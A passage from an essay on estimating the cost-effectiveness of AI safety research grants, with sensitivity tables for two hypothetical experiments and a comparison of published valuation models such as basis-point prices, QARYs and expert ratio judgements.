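| Twice as many future people | Total value doubles | Total value doubles | Rescales |
| $5.4 million per basis point instead of $100 million | $3 million becomes $162,000 | $0 | A drops below its cost |
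| Average instead of median for Sempere's benchmark | $801,000 becomes about $220,000 | $0 | A drops below its cost |
| 2% chance of harm, at $26.7 million per basis point | $801,000 becomes $267,000 | $0 | A drops below its cost |
| 10% risk of takeover instead of 40% | 0.0005% becomes 0.00033% | 0.0004% | B overtakes A |
| Future after a takeover worth 30% instead of nothing | 0.0005% becomes 0.00029% | 0.0004% becomes 0.00033% | B overtakes A |
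| 2% chance of harm, in future-improvement | 0.0005% becomes 0.00017% | 0.0004% | B overtakes A |
| Relevance of 1 for A instead of 10, with 5 for B | 10 QARYs become 1 | 5 QARYs | B overtakes A |

The number of future people and the price of a basis point matter only to a funder who might keep the money or spend it on something other than safety research, such as bed nets.

Some of the most important inputs are ordinary facts about the experiment. At *P* = 40%, B overtakes A if A's chance of success is below 24%, rather than the assumed 30%, or if the chance of adoption is below 8%, rather than the assumed 10%. The funder could ask a few developers what evidence would persuade them to use the detector. That would cost far less than $300,000 and could change the decision. The funder can't learn the probability of a takeover to within a few percentage points by asking people.

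### Comparing the real cases

| Case | What it measures | Where the main numbers came from | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's bar | Price of a basis point | One unnamed project that funders came to support | Whether a well-understood grant is worth its price |
| Sempere's thresholds | Price of a basis point | Sempere's own ranges | Which proposals to reject or fund quickly |
| Jones's model | Best share of national income to spend | The value of a statistical life and assumed risks | How much a government should spend |
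| Hassan's calculator | Donations that would do as much good as a career | Published data and a reader's guess about the field's effect | Whether to do safety research or earn money to donate |
| CAIS's models | Research labour | Guesses by programme staff and CAIS's own weights | Which training programme to expand |
| Sempere's experiments with experts | Ratios between works or grants | The judgement of six researchers | Which of two very unequal options is better |
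| Stein-Perlman's unit | Percentage gain in the value of the future | Judgements that are mostly unpublished | How to divide money between kinds of work |
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 model | Healthy life per $1,000 | Defaults that one of its makers advised users not to trust | How much risk of harm a donor can accept |

The best evidence in these cases is about people and costs, such as the cost of saving a life or the number of students who attend a course. None of the cases measures how much a piece of research reduces existential risk. Asking the organisations themselves is unlikely to produce a reliable measure. *Thresholds 1* reports that SoGive was seeking charities' estimates of how much they reduce risk, but expected the estimates to be biased.

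Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. A friend of Zhang's reached a slightly lower price than Zhang by dividing the community's money by the remaining risk, then allowing for marginal grants being less effective than average ones. Sempere used a similar method to find the lower threshold but didn't make that allowance, and got only about a twentieth of Zhang's $100 million. Zhang also mentioned a grantmaker with similar numbers, and a reader asked whether this was someone who had already answered on the same page. It was a different person, but if it had been the same one and nobody had asked, readers could easily have counted one opinion twice.

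Hassan now recommends that users of the career calculator enter their own numbers. This is sensible advice for all of these models, but readers can follow it only where the author has published the steps. They can replace the 5% in Hassan's spreadsheet or a relevance weight in CAIS's code, but not Zhang's unnamed project or Stein-Perlman's private conversion rates, though these may rest on better knowledge of the grants.

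A funder choosing between A and B can measure the value of what B achieves only through future-improvement or direct comparison by experts. Almost any scale works for choosing between A and a similar detector experiment with a 15% chance of success. A is worth twice as much in basis points, dollars, lives and future-improvement, regardless of the price of a basis point or the risk of takeover, though the two tie in QARYs.

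One solution is to use different units for different groups of projects. *Relative value functions* warns that if people value everything in microdooms, their estimates for global health will be almost meaningless. But the alternative it considers, a hundred or more units with a rule book for converting between them, would be slow to maintain and hard to change. It is also hard to know which units will be useful before making the estimates. For A and B, the rule book would have to convert a basis point of risk into a percentage gain in surviving futures. A basis point is worth a gain of 0.017% at a 40% risk of takeover and 0.011% at a 10% risk, which is enough of a difference to change which experiment gets funding.
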